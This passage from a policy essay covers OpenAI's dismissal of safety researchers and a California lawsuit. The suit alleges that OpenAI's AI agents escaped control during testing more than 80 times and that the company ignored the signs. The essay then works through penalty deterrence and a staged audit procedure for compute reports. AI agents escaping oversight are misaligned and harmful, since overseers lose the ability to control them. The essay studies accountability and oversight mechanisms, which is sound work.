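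OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps individual cases private. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

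While the evidence stays private, outsiders can't tell whether Korbak and his colleagues broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a rule to remove critics. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what they did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants clear rules for contact between staff and auditors. With such rules, the company could punish real leaks, and employees would know what they were allowed to say.

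### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance.

Much of the case concerns the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking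 risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

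Other plaintiffs are making related arguments. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same state law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed the dangers of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

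If California wins, developers will have a strong reason to make their public claims accurate, but they may also make fewer of them. The state relies partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, so another company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to disclose less. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by imposing much smaller penalties on companies that report a failure promptly than on companies that hide one.

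### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if the expected loss from breaking it exceeds the gain:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance that a checker catches the breach, L is the developer's loss if caught, and G is the gain from the breach. Suppose a secret training run would earn a developer an extra $100 million. To deter the run, the loss must exceed $125 million if the chance of detection is 80%, or $500 million if it is 20%.

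Fines alone are unlikely to be this large. At an 80% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum of $1 million deters only breaches worth less than $800,000. The example run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, so the fine would add less than 1% to the cost of the run. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be

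80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. A court order could also force the company to change how it tests models. Losing a big customer or having to delay a share sale might hurt OpenAI more than any of the fines.

The gain from a breach could also be too large for any penalty to outweigh. War on the Rocks points out that a country expecting a lasting monopoly from a small lead has little reason to accept monitoring. The same is true of a company that expects to win the whole market. Detection would still be useful if it came early enough for others to respond or for the company's board to stop the run, because either response would reduce the gain.

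### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose ten companies each publish 26 compute reports a year, a total of 260, and one of the reports is false. The auditor's tests catch a false report 80% of the time but also raise an alarm about 2% of honest ones. In an average year, they produce 0.8 real alarms and

259 × 0.02 = 5.18 false ones.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 5.18) ≈ 13%.

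An auditor who published every alarm as an accusation would be wrong about six times out of seven and would accuse each honest company roughly once every two years, giving companies good reason to leave the scheme. Ignoring the alarms would be just as bad, since one of them may well have been triggered by the false report.

The auditor should therefore begin with a private query. Many alarms will have ordinary causes, such as a broken meter or a job logged twice, which the company can explain with records. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the auditor inspects the site or the logs, and publishes a finding only after that.

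Suppose nine in ten honest companies can clear up an alarm by explaining it, but only one in ten dishonest companies can talk its way out. Suppose also that an inspection confirms 95% of the false reports that reach it and wrongly condemns 1% of the honest ones. If the errors at each stage are independent, the average year looks like this:

| Stage | False reports still in question | Honest reports still in question | Share that are false |
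|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.80 | 5.18 | 13% |
| After the explanation | 0.72 | 0.52 | 58% |
| After the inspection | 0.68 | 0.005 | 99% |

A published finding would now almost always be correct. But a cheat has more chances to escape, so the overall chance of catching a false report falls from 80% to 68%. In the example of the $100 million secret run, the loss needed to deter it rises from $125 million to about $146 million.

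The procedure also protects secrets, because the ten companies together would face only about 1.2 inspections a year. They could agree in advance on a yearly quota, as the European states did in Stockholm. With so few inspections expected, the quota should be easier to settle than it was in 1963. The auditor should also publish any refusal to explain or to admit inspectors, because otherwise a company could stop the process at the first query. The auditor should describe it as a refusal, not as proof of cheating.

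Deadlines matter too, because the example run lasts only 29 days. If it starts just after one report, the company can leave it out of the next report, two weeks later. Suppose the auditor then raises the alarm at once, the company has 48 hours to explain, and inspectors can arrive within another week. They would be on site by day 23, while the chips are still running.
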